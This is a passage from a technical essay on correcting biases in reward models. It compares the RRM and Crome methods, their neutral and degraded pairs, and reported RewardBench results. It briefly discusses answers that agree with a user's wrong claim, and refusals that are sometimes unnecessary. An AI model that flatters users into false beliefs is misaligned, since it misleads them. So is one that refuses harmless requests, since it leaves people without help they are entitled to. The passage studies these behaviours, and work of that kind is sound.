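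- A neutral pair. The poor answer and its longer version appear again under an unrelated question, such as the capital of Australia. They tie.

The upgraded pair alone would not show whether the new version won because it was more complete or because it was longer. If completeness adds 0.3 units of content and b is the weight per 100 tokens, the log-odds of the new version winning are 0.3 + 0.4b. Under the question about Australia, completeness about eggs is worthless, so the log-odds are 0.4b, and labelling the pair a tie pushes b towards zero. Training on both pairs therefore puts the weight on completeness rather than length. The same reasoning applies to any other feature that changed in the rewrite, including ones nobody noticed.

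Kim and colleagues tried to hold length fixed while changing the content. Crome allows length to change and uses the neutral pair to cancel its effect, which makes the rewriter's task easier. It also makes neutral pairs from the original human comparisons. As in RRM, a filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% over their baselines, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning, though another passage in the paper puts the average gain at up to 4.5%. Crome also improved best-of-N selection on RewardBench, a safety test and school mathematics, and the gains persisted as N increased. This matters for unlisted biases because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer with some rare feature that the reward model scores too highly.

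The gain on reasoning contrasts with RRM's loss. This may be because Crome's degraded pairs directly train the reward model to penalize errors, which counteracts ties between correct and incorrect answers. This is only a guess, since the two papers' experiments differ in other ways.

Crome still needs a list, but of qualities instead of biases. If the language model leaves appropriate caution off the list, for example, no degraded pair will show that deleting a warning makes an answer worse. A language model that favors elaborate answers, as Qwen3-8B does, might also wrongly list detail as a quality, and Crome would then train the reward model to prefer detailed answers.

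### Biases that depend on the prompt

Agreement with the user is hard for either method to correct because it depends on both the answer and the prompt. Suppose a user writes, "Soft-boiled eggs take 20 minutes, right?" One answer agrees, the other gives the correct time, and the annotator prefers the first. RRM keeps that label. None of the answers about mortgages or vaccines agrees or disagrees with the user, so the ties provide no evidence about agreement. In the relevance pairs, the agreeing answer beats all four others.

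Crome's neutral pairs have the same limitation, because neither answer agrees with anything in a question about Australia. A degraded pair could help, since an answer with the wrong time would lose on accuracy. Such a pair is less likely to help when there is no fact to check, as when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, unless the language model has listed candor as a quality.

A preference can also appear only for certain requests. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork's model gave no significant bonus for lists on a broad mixture of prompts (0.02, with a margin of 0.14), but a large one on requests for how-to guides (2.30). An average over all prompts would have missed this bonus. RRM might reduce it, because RRM can label an answer with a list and one without as tied under a how-to prompt. But the reward model could still learn to give the bonus only to relevant answers. Some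 of the bonus may be deserved, since lists are often useful in how-to guides.

### Biases that annotators share

RRM's ties can still push b towards zero if annotators like length for its own sake, because a rule, rather than people, sets their labels. The same rule would remove a preference that people have good reason to hold, such as one for clear prose. RRM can't distinguish the two because it uses no information about why people prefer something.

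The LMArena refusals are harder to correct. Both the refusal and the unsafe answer respond to the user's request, so RRM keeps the voters' label. Crome could add pairs in which the safer answer wins if the language model lists safety as a quality, but the original votes would remain in the training data.

Movva and colleagues corrected the votes only after reading examples and deciding that the voters were wrong. But disliking refusals is partly reasonable, because some refusals are unnecessary. Reversing a vote against a refusal is right when the request was toxic but wrong when it was harmless, and a single number for refusals doesn't separate the two cases.
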